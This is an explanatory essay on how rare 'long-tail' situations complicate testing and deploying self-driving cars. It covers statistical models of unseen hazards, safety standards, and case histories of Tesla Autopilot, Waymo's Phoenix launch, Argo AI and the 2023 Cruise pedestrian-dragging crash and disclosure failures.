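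That ratio of about eight to one is for an unchanged car in different weather. The method could in principle apply to new software, though the paper leaves that for later work. To use it that way, the assessor would need good grounds for believing that the new version is no worse than the old one, which is usually what the testing is meant to find out.

### The heavy-tail ceiling

Rare events can complicate making a car safe as well as proving that it is safe. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that if dangerous surprises follow a heavy-tailed distribution, a developer may never reach acceptable safety by fixing each failure found in test driving. In his example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, perfectly fixing every kind that turns up in a billion test miles raises the average distance between surprises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

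Real surprises presumably range from fairly common to extremely rare. In the following illustrative model, which is not Koopman's, the i-th most common kind of dangerous event occurs at a rate of c/i^a per mile. Here c is the rate of the most common kind, and a, which must be greater than 1, determines how quickly the rates fall down the list. The model also assumes that the developer permanently fixes each kind the first time a car meets it.

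After m miles, the cars have almost certainly met any kind whose rate is well above 1/m, and almost certainly not met any kind whose rate is well below it. The boundary lies where c/i^a equals 1/m, at rank i = (cm)^(1/a). The remaining danger is roughly the sum of all the rates beyond that rank:

c/(a − 1) × (cm)^−(1 − 1/a)

The danger from kinds of situation not yet met therefore falls in proportion to m^−(1 − 1/a) as the miles m increase. With a = 2, it falls as one over the square root of m, so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as many miles. With a = 1.5, the tail is heavier and a tenfold cut takes 1,000 times as many. With a = 3, it takes about 32 times as many.

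By contrast, the remaining danger falls exponentially when the list is short. If there are 100 equally likely kinds, each occurring at a rate of s per mile, the chance that the cars have not met a particular kind after m miles is e^(−sm). The table compares the two cases when both start with about one dangerous event every 6,100 miles. In the heavy-tailed case, a is 2 and the most common kind occurs once in 10,000 miles.

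| Miles driven so far | Average miles to the next event of a new kind, heavy tail | The same, 100 equally likely kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,100 | 6,100 |
| 1 million | 113,000 | 31,500 |
| 10 million | 357,000 | 85 billion |
| 100 million | 1.1 million | practically never |
| 10 billion | 11 million | practically never |

After the first million miles, the developer with the heavy tail is ahead. Its most common problems turned up almost at once, so it has removed most of the danger with little effort. Ten million miles later, the other developer has finished fixing its problems, while the first is only starting on its rare ones. Fast early progress is therefore poor evidence that a driving system is nearly done, and might even be a sign of a heavy tail.

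A developer could check its own records for a heavy tail without assuming a particular formula. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked out that the share of future events that will be of new kinds roughly equals the share of past events whose kind has occurred exactly once. In the heavy-tailed example, the cars would have met about 177 kinds after 100 million miles, half of them only once. With the short list, hardly any kind would still have occurred only once after 10 million miles. But it is hard to decide which incidents are of the same kind. If two cars misread different hand-held signs, one reviewer might count one kind of event and another might count two.

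The model overestimates how reliably fixes work. Koopman points out that retraining may not cure a known problem, as with the school buses. But a single fix can also cover more than the model allows, because the model assumes that each kind of rare event needs its own. Uber's change to how its software tracked objects and the caution of Google's car around the duck both work for many kinds of events.

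Koopman drew a similar conclusion in 2018, arguing that cars need to cope with novelty and recognize surprises because developers can't collect them all beforehand. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post that uses self-driving cars as an example, makes the stronger claim that iterative improvement cannot handle long tails. The model doesn't support that, since the danger keeps falling, though more and more slowly. In practice, it has to fall far enough for people to accept what remains. Koopman now thinks that point is easily a decade away, if developers can reach it at all.

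### Rarity without a heavy tail

Liu and Feng blame rarity itself, whatever the shape of the tail, and their main argument is about training. A training program samples situations, computes an adjustment to the model from each one, and averages the adjustments. If only one situation in a million contains useful information about danger, the average is mostly noise from the other 999,999. Liu and Feng prove that the variance of this average is at least a million times higher than if the program had ignored the ordinary situations, assuming that the adjustments from ordinary situations average out to zero and are individually about as large as those from dangerous ones. They defend the assumption about size mainly for the start of training.

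Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but they define rarity as a logarithm, so making an event ten times less likely increases the variance at least tenfold. Even that growth is a problem, because ordinary examples in driving data often outnumber dangerous ones by more than a million to one. Liu and Feng say existing methods for rebalancing data cope with ratios of up to about a thousand to one. Learning also gets harder as the car gets safer, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

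They are probably right about learning a rare event that somebody has already identified, where the rest of the distribution hardly matters. They are less convincing about how much danger remains from events nobody has encountered. Koopman compares 100 kinds of surprise with 100,000, keeping the overall rarity the same. How much of the danger testing uncovers then depends only on how the danger is spread across the kinds.

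Liu and Feng note that people learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training, so huge amounts of driving data can't be strictly necessary. They want models that reason better about unfamiliar situations, more data on rare events, and measures that make dangerous moments less frequent, such as defensive driving and roadside sensors. Their own work makes better use of rare events in testing.

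### Testing only the dangerous moments

In a simulator, testers can use importance sampling, which means staging dangerous moments far more often than they occur on real roads and then correcting for the difference. Suppose another driver cuts in sharply once in 100,000 real encounters. If the testers stage this in one simulated encounter out of ten, it occurs 10,000 times too often, so they count each resulting crash as one ten-thousandth of a crash. The estimated crash rate is still right on average, but takes far fewer simulated miles to obtain.

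In longer scenes, several vehicles each make many choices, and testers have to multiply the corrections for all of them. A few simulated crashes can then end up with weights so large that they dominate the results. Dense reinforcement learning, which Feng, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Nature* in 2023, is meant to prevent this. A program learns to move the surrounding vehicles in ways that could cause a crash, but it trains only on the critical moments, and at other times the traffic behaves normally. The researchers reported that this made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster, which would reduce 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000.

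*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, 2018) addresses the same task for learned systems more generally. The researchers wanted to find the situations in which a system fails and estimate how often it fails. Because a good system rarely fails, they used weaker versions of it, which fail more often, to learn where to look.

Simulation also eases the problem of new software, because a developer can rerun the tests on every version. But *Efficient Black box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* warns that testing successive versions on a fixed set of scenarios leads to overfitting and false confidence, and recommends changing the scenarios as the software changes.

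To correct for staging an event too often, testers need to know how often it really happens. They also need to have included the event in the simulator. If nobody has programmed a person holding a stop sign upside down, running the simulator 100,000 times faster will not produce one. Koopman's 2018 slides contain the same criticism of closed test courses. The simulated road users must also behave realistically, and Liu and Feng acknowledge that errors in that behavior can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is. Accelerated testing works well for the rarity Liu and Feng describe, but it does little about Koopman's unlisted kinds of event.

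Mcity (2019), the University of Michigan's center for testing automated vehicles, proposed combining accelerated tests of the situations behind the most common crashes with checks of everyday driving and a set of difficult corner cases. These tests would catch many problems, but someone still has to think of the corner cases.

### What the standards ask for

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, and the Tempe car reported none. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers cases like Tempe, in which a system has no fault but its design or its abilities fall short. Developers who follow it sort scenarios by whether they know about them and whether the car handles them safely. Cases from the earlier history fit the scheme as follows:

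| | The car handles it safely | The car does not |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows about it | A stop sign on a post at a junction | Standing water on fast roads, once Waymo had found the problem |
| The developer does not know about it | A woman in a wheelchair chasing a duck, before Google's car met her | A walking person whose label keeps changing, before the Tempe crash |

Engineers handle known dangerous scenarios by redesigning the car or restricting where it may drive. They look for unknown ones through test driving, simulation and reports from cars already in service. Then they have to argue that the remaining unknown dangerous scenarios pose an acceptably small risk. Nobody can count unknown scenarios, so this last step relies on sampling. If the developer's target is a maximum death rate, the 3/n bound applies again, and the developer needs hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

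UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020 whose drafting Koopman led, is built around the safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A claim such as "the car will not hit people crossing at night" might depend on narrower claims that the sensors detect a person from far enough away, that the software predicts where she is going, and that the brakes can stop the car in time. The developer needs evidence for each claim, and an independent assessor looks for gaps. An assessor of Uber's car might well have asked what happened to the prediction when an object's label changed.

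UL 4600 contains long lists of hazards and pitfalls that developers must consider. It encourages them to use evidence from operation, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note, but it sets neither a maximum crash rate nor a minimum test mileage. A developer can therefore comply with the standard and still be wrong about how often its cars will kill someone. A persuasive safety case may rest on a false assumption, or omit a hazard that neither the developer nor the assessor thought of. To compensate, the standard has developers monitor the cars after release and revise the case when an assumption proves false.

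Koopman, Kane and Black doubt anyone can ever show that a developer has found every edge case. They suggest a company could instead argue that it will notice near misses and fix their causes before a similar situation kills someone. This depends on new situations arriving one at a time, and they list several that would not, including wildfires, Halloween costumes and the change to daylight saving time. San Francisco's power cut was another such situation, and it left no time to write, test and release a fix.

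## Two routes to market, 2015 to 2024

No developer can find every rare case before it starts selling. In driver assistance, the customer corrects the software's mistakes, so a company can sell the product while mistakes are still frequent and use the revenue to improve it. A robotaxi company has to be able to handle rare cases, or keep its cars away from them, before it carries its first passenger without a driver.

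Google tried driver assistance first. Around 2013 it let employees commute in cars that drove themselves on freeways, and told them to keep watching the road. John Krafcik, later Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that cameras in the cars had recorded people putting on make-up, handling their phones and, in one case, sleeping at 56 mph. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) says that early tests of systems that relied on human intervention convinced the company to build cars that never need a human driver. By 2020 this account also served Waymo's interests as a rival of Tesla, but Google had given up a product it might have sold years before it had a robotaxi.

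### Autopilot and the crossing truck

Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015 as a software update for cars its customers already owned. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and Tesla told drivers to stay ready to take over. On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown was driving at 74 mph with Autopilot on, on a highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across his lanes. Neither Brown nor the car braked. The car went under the trailer, which tore off the car's roof, and Brown died.

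*Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (NTSB, 2017) attributes the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. It also says Autopilot's design contributed by letting him stop attending to the road for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. NHTSA had closed its own inquiry into the crash in January 2017 without finding a defect. It estimated that Brown should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds. The agencies disagreed more about whether a manufacturer is responsible for misuse that its design makes easy than about the facts.

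Autopilot measured a driver's attention by the force of his hands on the steering wheel. The workplace-safety magazine EHS Today reported that Brown's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes he spent on Autopilot. A driver can watch the road with his hands in his lap, so steering force is a poor measure of attention, and the 25-second figure doesn't show where Brown was looking. Good Morning America reported that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the system gave the driver "far too much leeway" to divert his attention.

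A truck turning across a highway is an ordinary event. Tesla had designed Autopilot for freeways, where no vehicle should cross, but customers could switch it on elsewhere. Brown therefore had to make up for the software's limitations in many ordinary situations as well as in rare ones. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers confine such systems to the roads they were designed for and find better ways to check that drivers are paying attention. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver.

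### Why supervision gets worse as failures get rarer

The number of crashes per mile in a supervised car is roughly the number of software failures per mile multiplied by the share of failures the driver doesn't catch. Better software reduces the number of failures but tends to increase the share that drivers miss. The table uses invented figures to show how these two effects can combine.

| Failures that need the driver | Share the driver misses | Resulting crashes |
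|---|---|---|
| One per 100 miles | 1 in 10,000 | One per million miles |
| One per 10,000 miles | 1 in 50 | One per 500,000 miles |
| One per million miles | 1 in 2 | One per 2 million miles |

In the middle row, the software is a hundred times better than in the top row, but the car crashes twice as often. If the software keeps improving, the car eventually becomes safer than at the start even if the driver has almost stopped watching, because the car can't crash more often than the software fails. The danger is greatest when the software is good enough to make people relax but not good enough to drive without them.

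One reason the share of missed failures should rise is that people overlook things they don't expect. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2005, volunteers searched pictures for a target object. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. A driver watching for an error that happens once a year has a much rarer target than Wolfe's volunteers had, although driving is a different task from searching pictures.

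Drivers' own experience also misleads them. Someone who drives 10,000 miles without a failure might reasonably feel that the system works, but by the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as three failures per 10,000 miles. Each time the driver glances at a phone and nothing happens, the habit gets a little stronger. Tesla had data from hundreds of thousands of cars, so it could know that such failures occurred daily somewhere in its fleet, even though most of its customers had never seen one.

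The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified a further problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. An operator with nothing to do gets out of practice and loses track of the situation, and the automation hands over control just when the situation is too difficult for it. A driver who looks up from a phone may have only a second or two to work out what is happening before acting.

All this makes the middle row of the table plausible but doesn't establish that any particular product has reached it. To find out, someone would have to measure both failures and missed failures as the software improves, and manufacturers have published neither measurement.

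### Full Self-Driving and the 2023 recall

Tesla began selling Full Self-Driving as an option in October 2016. In 2020 it let selected customers try the software on city streets, and by the end of 2022 anyone in North America who had paid for it could switch it on. Despite its name, the software was a driver-assistance system that the driver had to supervise throughout. Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name in 2024.

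City streets contain many more kinds of situation than freeways, and Tesla's software made mistakes in common ones. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because the software might, for instance, drive straight from a turn-only lane or roll through a stop sign. Tesla could keep selling because the driver was supposed to intervene. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which had killed a pedestrian.

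The largest recall came in December 2023, after a NHTSA investigation that began with Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles. Tesla recalled more than two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot did too little to prevent driver misuse. By the time NHTSA closed the investigation the following April, it had reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard had been visible for five seconds or more, so many of the drivers who crashed had time to avoid it. Because the data cover only crashes, they don't show how often other drivers took over in time.

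Tesla's remedy was a software update that added warnings. Steven Shladover, an engineer who has worked on automated driving for decades, argued in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* that this was far too weak. Ford and General Motors used infrared cameras to check where the driver was looking, and Tesla could have done the same and confined Autopilot to suitable roads, but he says the company refused. NHTSA also doubted the remedy and opened a new inquiry after at least 20 crashes in cars that had received the update. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it.

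Eye-tracking and road restrictions would have made the product more annoying and less useful without helping the software handle any more situations. Both are therefore safety work that puts the seller at a disadvantage. A robotaxi company doesn't face this choice because its car has no driver to monitor.

### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo decides separately whether to release each combination of vehicle, software, area and use. Webb and colleagues describe how it did so in 2020, and *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the criteria in more detail. The company considers a release ready when it presents no unreasonable risk, which is also how the car industry's standards define safety.

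Some of the work replaces the driver as the backup when equipment fails. In an ordinary car, a person can still press the brake pedal when the electronics fail. Waymo's cars instead have duplicate steering and braking motors and a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails.

Waymo tests its driving software on thousands of simulated emergencies, such as another car cutting across its path. It compares the results with a model of a human driver who is sober and looking at the hazard, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. Analysts record whether the software avoids each collision and how serious any injury would be. Each group of scenarios has its own pass mark. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), engineers prepare for each new area by reusing some scenarios from earlier releases and creating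 others to cover what has changed. They also report how the area differs from earlier ones.

Waymo then estimates how often the software would crash if it drove alone. In one method, engineers replay old recordings with the new software in control. In another, test cars drive on public roads with an operator on board, and whenever the operator takes over, a simulation continues the drive as if nobody had. The simulation has to predict how other people would have reacted. For example, an operator might keep the car moving past a pedestrian when the software would have braked. The driver behind then has no reason to slow down, but probably would have slowed if the car had braked, so a simulation that replayed that driver's actual path would produce a false collision. Analysts add the simulated collisions to the real ones and compare the rate at each level of severity with that of human drivers.

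These methods work best for situations that Waymo has thought of or recorded. For the rest, Favarò and colleagues suggest tracking how quickly the company discovers new kinds of scenario with a high potential for injury. If test cars keep finding new ones as often as before, many more probably remain. This reasoning is similar to Turing and Good's method of estimating how much is still unseen. Waymo treats the discovery rate as one input to a qualitative judgment, and hasn't published what rate it would accept.

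Another criterion, "impeded progress", covers improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff must collect. It also limits how much these events may contribute to collisions. A stranded car makes its passenger late and can block an ambulance, so reducing these events improves both safety and service.

Finally, reviewers weigh the results together. A Safety Board that includes executives from the safety, engineering and product departments settles the most important issues, and Waymo says it postpones a step when the review finds it isn't ready. Favarò and colleagues say nobody can yet combine all the sources of risk into a single figure, so the decision rests partly on expert judgment. The method is much more thorough than counting miles, but they publish no pass marks and the reviewers work for the company that wants to launch, so outsiders have to take a good deal of it on trust.

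### Phoenix, October 2020

In the summer of 2019, Waymo began carrying a few hundred selected customers without a driver and required them to keep their experiences confidential, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). Waymo (2020) announced on October 8, 2020 that members of its public ride service could also ride without a driver. The service area was 50 square miles, according to an Associated Press figure cited in Newser's *Waymo Launches Fully Driverless Ride Service* (2020). The cars used roads with speed limits up to 45 mph and did not drive themselves in heavy rain or dust storms.

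*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reports the road record behind the launch. In 2019 Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with an operator on board, and by September 2020 they had driven 65,000 miles without one. The record contains 47 contacts with other road users, 18 real and 29 that simulations predicted would have happened if the operator had not taken over. The count includes even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. Eight contacts, three of them real, were serious enough to set off an airbag, and none was likely to cause severe injury. In all eight, another road user had broken a rule or made an error.

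This was a good record, but it could not show that Waymo's cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do. By the 3/n rule, 6.1 million miles without a death are consistent with a death rate up to about 45 times the human rate. For the 65,000 driverless miles, the limit is more than 4,000 times the human rate. Most of the miles were also driven with 2019 software, while the cars offering rides to passengers ran a later version.

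Waymo's stronger protection was to start small. Before the pandemic, its service around Phoenix provided at most 2,000 rides a week, and 5 to 10 per cent of those were driverless. If all 2,000 had been driverless and had averaged five miles, the cars would have driven about half a million miles in a year. Even at ten times the death rate of human drivers, they would have killed someone about once every 17 years. A small launch limits the harm from a mistaken safety judgment, but the mistake also takes longer to discover because the cars drive so few miles.

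The launch also had commercial value. Claims Journal's *Waymo Opens Driverless Robo-Taxi Service to the Public in Phoenix* (2020) described Waymo as ahead of its rivals in running a paid driverless service. Cruise, which General Motors controlled, was still testing in San Francisco and had no public service. The article also noted that Waymo had raised more than $3 billion that year. A company without such backing might not have been able to wait until 2020, eleven years after the project started, to open a service in a few suburbs.

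### Ford closes Argo AI

In 2017, Ford promised to invest $1 billion in Argo AI, and Volkswagen later became an investor too. By May 2022, Argo was running driverless cars in Miami and Austin, though only for its own employees. That October, Ford wrote off $2.7 billion of its investment and Argo closed.

Ford gave mainly economic reasons. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off and that Ford wouldn't necessarily have to develop the technology itself. Argo had failed to attract new investors. Ford preferred to spend the money on driver assistance, which it could sell to many more customers much sooner.

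No serious crash preceded the decision to stop funding Argo. Argo may well have been a careful company, but each year spent on rare cases cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and neither Ford nor Volkswagen wanted to keep paying. Farley's reasoning makes sense if rare cases take a long time to handle and another company might handle them first. Ford could then buy the result, and until then sell cars that its customers supervise as they drive.

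### Cruise expands

Cruise, by contrast, tried to grow quickly. General Motors expected it to bring in a billion dollars of revenue in 2025, and in 2023 Cruise was preparing to start service in one city after another. On August 10, 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, over the objections of city officials.

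Cruise's earlier failures gave the officials reasons to object. Missy Cummings, who had advised NHTSA on safety, lists them in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. In June 2022, a Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn because its software wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn. The oncoming car hit it, injuring people in both. In March 2023, another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where the back was, and had rejected lidar data that located it correctly. Cruise cars had also driven through firefighting scenes and over fallen power lines, and about twenty of them once jammed a street after losing contact with the remote-operations center.

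A week after the commission's vote, a fire truck and a Cruise car collided, injuring a passenger in the car. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued the permits for driverless operation, asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the DMV's investigation. Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI*, written that month, attributes most of the cars' mistakes to out-of-distribution data. That may explain why the software made them, but fire engines and articulated buses are common in San Francisco, so a company planning to expand there could have known that its cars needed to handle them.

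### October 2, 2023

At about 9:30 that evening, an empty Cruise car waited at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman crossed the far side of the intersection against her signal. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

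| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman crossed the Cruise car's lane. The software predicted that she would be gone in time, and the car accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan met, but the software did not consider a collision between them |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocked her way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan |
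| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software lost track of her, and afterwards detected her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She entered the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. The car was going 18.4 mph and did not brake |
| −0.25 | The software ordered the car to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hit her at 18.6 mph, and then ran over her with a front wheel |
| 1.78 | The car stopped |
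| 1.83 | It set off again to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | It stopped for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

Exponent found that the Cruise car could have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. A rough calculation supports this. Hard braking at 0.8 g stops a car traveling at 18.4 mph in about 14 feet, which would have left the Cruise car about a quarter of a second to respond. No human driver reacts that quickly, but a driver who had just seen a car hit someone in the next lane might already have been slowing down. The Cruise car instead kept its speed and then gently accelerated.

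Koopman thinks the car may also have broken California law by accelerating towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The law requires drivers to slow down or take any other action necessary for the pedestrian's safety, so Cruise could have argued that an accurate prediction made slowing down unnecessary. The prediction was correct, since she left the lane well ahead of the car. But accelerating left the car less time to react if anything unexpected happened.

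### How the car came to drag her

After the impact, the car's software had to either keep the car in place or move it out of traffic. It classified the collision as a side impact because it had lost track of the woman and the lidar could detect little so close to the car. Its estimate of the car's position was also wrong. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's conclusion that these errors led the car to drive on when it should have made an emergency stop.

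The car dragged her while making a safe stop, a maneuver meant to move it out of the lane so that nobody would run into it. A camera on its left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not identify them as a person. The car eventually stopped because the software mistook a wheel spinning against her body for a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

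The remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact. By then the car was already moving again, having waited only a twentieth of a second after stopping. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), another paper by Koopman, suggests that the car should have waited for a person to confirm that it could move, or that Cruise should have kept a safety driver on board. Waiting would have blocked the lane for at most a few more seconds before someone in Arizona could look.

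Koopman speculates that complaints about stalled cars blocking San Francisco's streets encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over so readily. If he is right, an effort to fix a common problem made a rare one worse. Neither commissioned report examined Cruise's safety engineering, so there is no direct evidence for this.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the crash an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case" when he decided to keep the fleet running. The sequence was certainly unusual. A Nissan knocked a pedestrian into the path of the Cruise car, which ran over her and lost track of her. But the car's most damaging mistake after the impact was to move again, and that mistake did not depend on most of the sequence. A rule that a car stays put after hitting something that might be a person would also cover a child who runs out from between parked cars, and engineers could write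 it without foreseeing the collision with the Nissan. Uber could have made similarly general changes before the Tempe crash.

### What Cruise told the regulators

Staff in San Francisco first classified the crash as minor, although contractors in Arizona had seen and heard the car run over a woman. Before four the next morning, someone wrote in the company's crisis channel that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 people at Cruise, including Vogt, knew about the dragging by the time the company was talking to regulators and the press.

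City officials saw the full video on October 3 and discussed the dragging. At a meeting with the DMV the same day, nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise later said a poor internet connection had interfered with the video, and the DMV says it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise staff also didn't discuss it with NHTSA, and they left it out of the written reports they sent NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash. They showed journalists a video that ended at the moment of impact.

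The company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting press reports that a robotaxi had trapped a pedestrian. Those reports were misleading because they left out the hit-and-run driver, but the account the leaders gave in response was misleading too.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 on the grounds that the company had misrepresented information and its cars were dangerous. According to Cruise, the DMV cited the company's failure to disclose, the morning after the crash, that the car had pulled forward and dragged the woman. In November, Cruise reported the dragging to NHTSA, recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision, and stopped operating nationwide.

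Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) lists the consequences inside the company: Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut 24 per cent of its workforce. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. According to Smart Cities Dive, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission also opened investigations. In 2024 Cruise paid $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It paid another $500,000 that year in a settlement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted that it had filed a false report.

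These penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were tiny next to the more than $10 billion that General Motors spent on Cruise, and the permits mattered more. General Motors still hoped to get the robotaxis back on the road in January 2024, when *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) reported on the Quinn Emanuel findings. Cruise later resumed some driving with people at the wheel. On December 10, 2024, General Motors said it would stop funding the robotaxi business, because expanding it would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market.

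### Did the safer product sell better?

The record up to 2024 broadly supports the idea that safety and commercial success went together for robotaxis. Waymo launched and expanded slowly, and by October 2024 it was providing more than 150,000 paid rides a week. Cruise grew faster, but one of its cars badly injured someone and the company lost its business. Both companies had to persuade regulators to allow driverless cars on California's streets, and a regulator could cut off all of Cruise's driverless revenue there in a day.

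Two companies are a small sample, and Cruise's fate had more than one cause. Koopman argues that Cruise had to shut down mainly because of what it failed to disclose, not because of the crash. If so, it might have kept its permits after a pause had it been honest, even with the same software. His argument is somewhat weakened by the fact that the DMV also called the cars unsafe in its order. But the earlier collisions and blocked streets had led at most to the loss of half the company's San Francisco fleet, only a week after it had won permission to expand.

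The incentive to be safe also took effect too late. Koopman says Cruise removed its safety drivers too early for the sake of business and publicity. The decision helped Cruise for a while, because driverless cars impressed investors and severe crashes are rare. A company that takes too much risk can benefit for millions of miles before an event ruins it. Handling the long tail responsibly did not guarantee a profit either, as Argo's investors had found.

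In driver assistance, commercial success depended much less on safety. Tesla delivered about 76,000 cars in 2016, the year Brown died, and 1.8 million in 2023, the year of the two-million-car recall. People bought Teslas for many reasons, so not all of this growth was due to Autopilot, but Autopilot's crashes evidently did not prevent it. When a driver failed to catch a mistake, Tesla could, and often did, say that the driver was responsible.

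Autopilot may nevertheless have prevented more crashes than it caused, but more than three years after Tesla began selling it, nobody outside the company could say whether it made driving safer. When NHTSA closed its first inquiry in 2017, it reported that crashes severe enough to set off an airbag had fallen by almost 40 per cent in Teslas after the installation of Autosteer, Autopilot's lane-keeping feature. Quality Control Systems, a statistics consultancy, later obtained the data and found that mileage figures were missing or incomplete for most of the cars. In the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59 per cent. Neither figure is reliable, partly because the data recorded whether a car had Autosteer but not whether it was switched on.

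When Ford and General Motors gave up on robotaxis, both said they would concentrate on driver assistance. Their systems used the eye-tracking cameras that Shladover recommends and worked hands-free only on roads the companies had approved. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Ford's system as well, after two fatal crashes in which Fords using it hit stationary vehicles at night.

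## How developers find, train on and work around rare cases

When engineers detect that a driving system has mishandled a rare situation, they search their recordings for similar cases, label them, retrain the model, replay the cases in simulation and release a new version. Driver-assistance and robotaxi companies both work this way. Neither can cover every rare situation, so a car also needs a safe fallback for those its developer hasn't addressed yet.

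### The data cycle

Tesla, for example, had trouble with stop signs half hidden by leaves. If a car fails to slow for such a sign and the driver brakes, the driver's correction marks the moment in the recording, but one recording is far too little to train on. In a 2020 talk, Andrej Karpathy explained that his team at Tesla collected more examples by training a rough detector for leaf-covered signs and sending it to customers' cars, which uploaded pictures whenever the detector triggered. Frequent false detections were acceptable because people sorted the pictures afterwards.

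People then labeled the real signs, and engineers added them to the training data and retrained the model. They tested the new version on leaf-covered signs they had kept out of training, and on older test cases to check whether anything else had got worse. If it passed, Tesla released it to customers, whose corrections started the cycle again.

A trigger is a condition that makes a car save or upload a recording. In 2021, Karpathy said Tesla had written 221 triggers for a project that taught its cars to judge distance and speed from cameras alone. Some activated when radar and cameras disagreed, or when an object appeared and vanished from one video frame to the next. Uber's software changed its label for Elaine Herzberg several times in the seconds before the Tempe crash, and a trigger for repeated label changes might have exposed that weakness earlier.

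Tesla also ran new models in "shadow mode", in which a model makes predictions in a customer's car without controlling the car. Engineers can then compare the predictions with what happened next. But the triggers that flag recordings catch only the kinds of trouble engineers anticipated. If the software makes a confident, consistent mistake and the driver doesn't react, the recording isn't flagged.

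Retraining is probably the least predictable step. Koopman suspects that end-to-end models make it harder. These models produce sophisticated driving with less initial engineering, but once one has learned an unwanted behavior, working out which data will change it can take a lot of effort.

### Learning from consequences

Many driving models learn by imitation. The training program shows the model a recording up to some moment and adjusts the model until it predicts what the human driver did next. This works well in situations that the recordings cover thoroughly, but rare situations provide few examples to copy. Careful drivers also seldom get into trouble, so the recordings contain little about how to get out of it.

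In reinforcement learning, the model drives in a simulator, and the training program rewards good outcomes and penalizes bad ones, such as collisions. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), a paper from Waymo, combined this with imitation. The researchers trained a model on more than 100,000 miles of city driving and grouped the test situations by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy groups, but adding simple rewards reduced failures in the hardest group by more than 38 per cent.

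About 60 per cent of the failures remained, but the improvement came from a different way of learning, so a shortage of recordings can't have been the only problem.

### Searching millions of miles for rare scenes

A robotaxi company records far more driving than anyone can watch. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo found 4,021 difficult scenes to publish for other researchers. Waymo's software had already labeled the position and movement of the objects it detected in the recordings. The researchers wrote rules to search these labels for events such as cyclists losing control or pedestrians stepping out from behind something. They used Google's general-purpose model Gemini to search the recordings for unusual objects.

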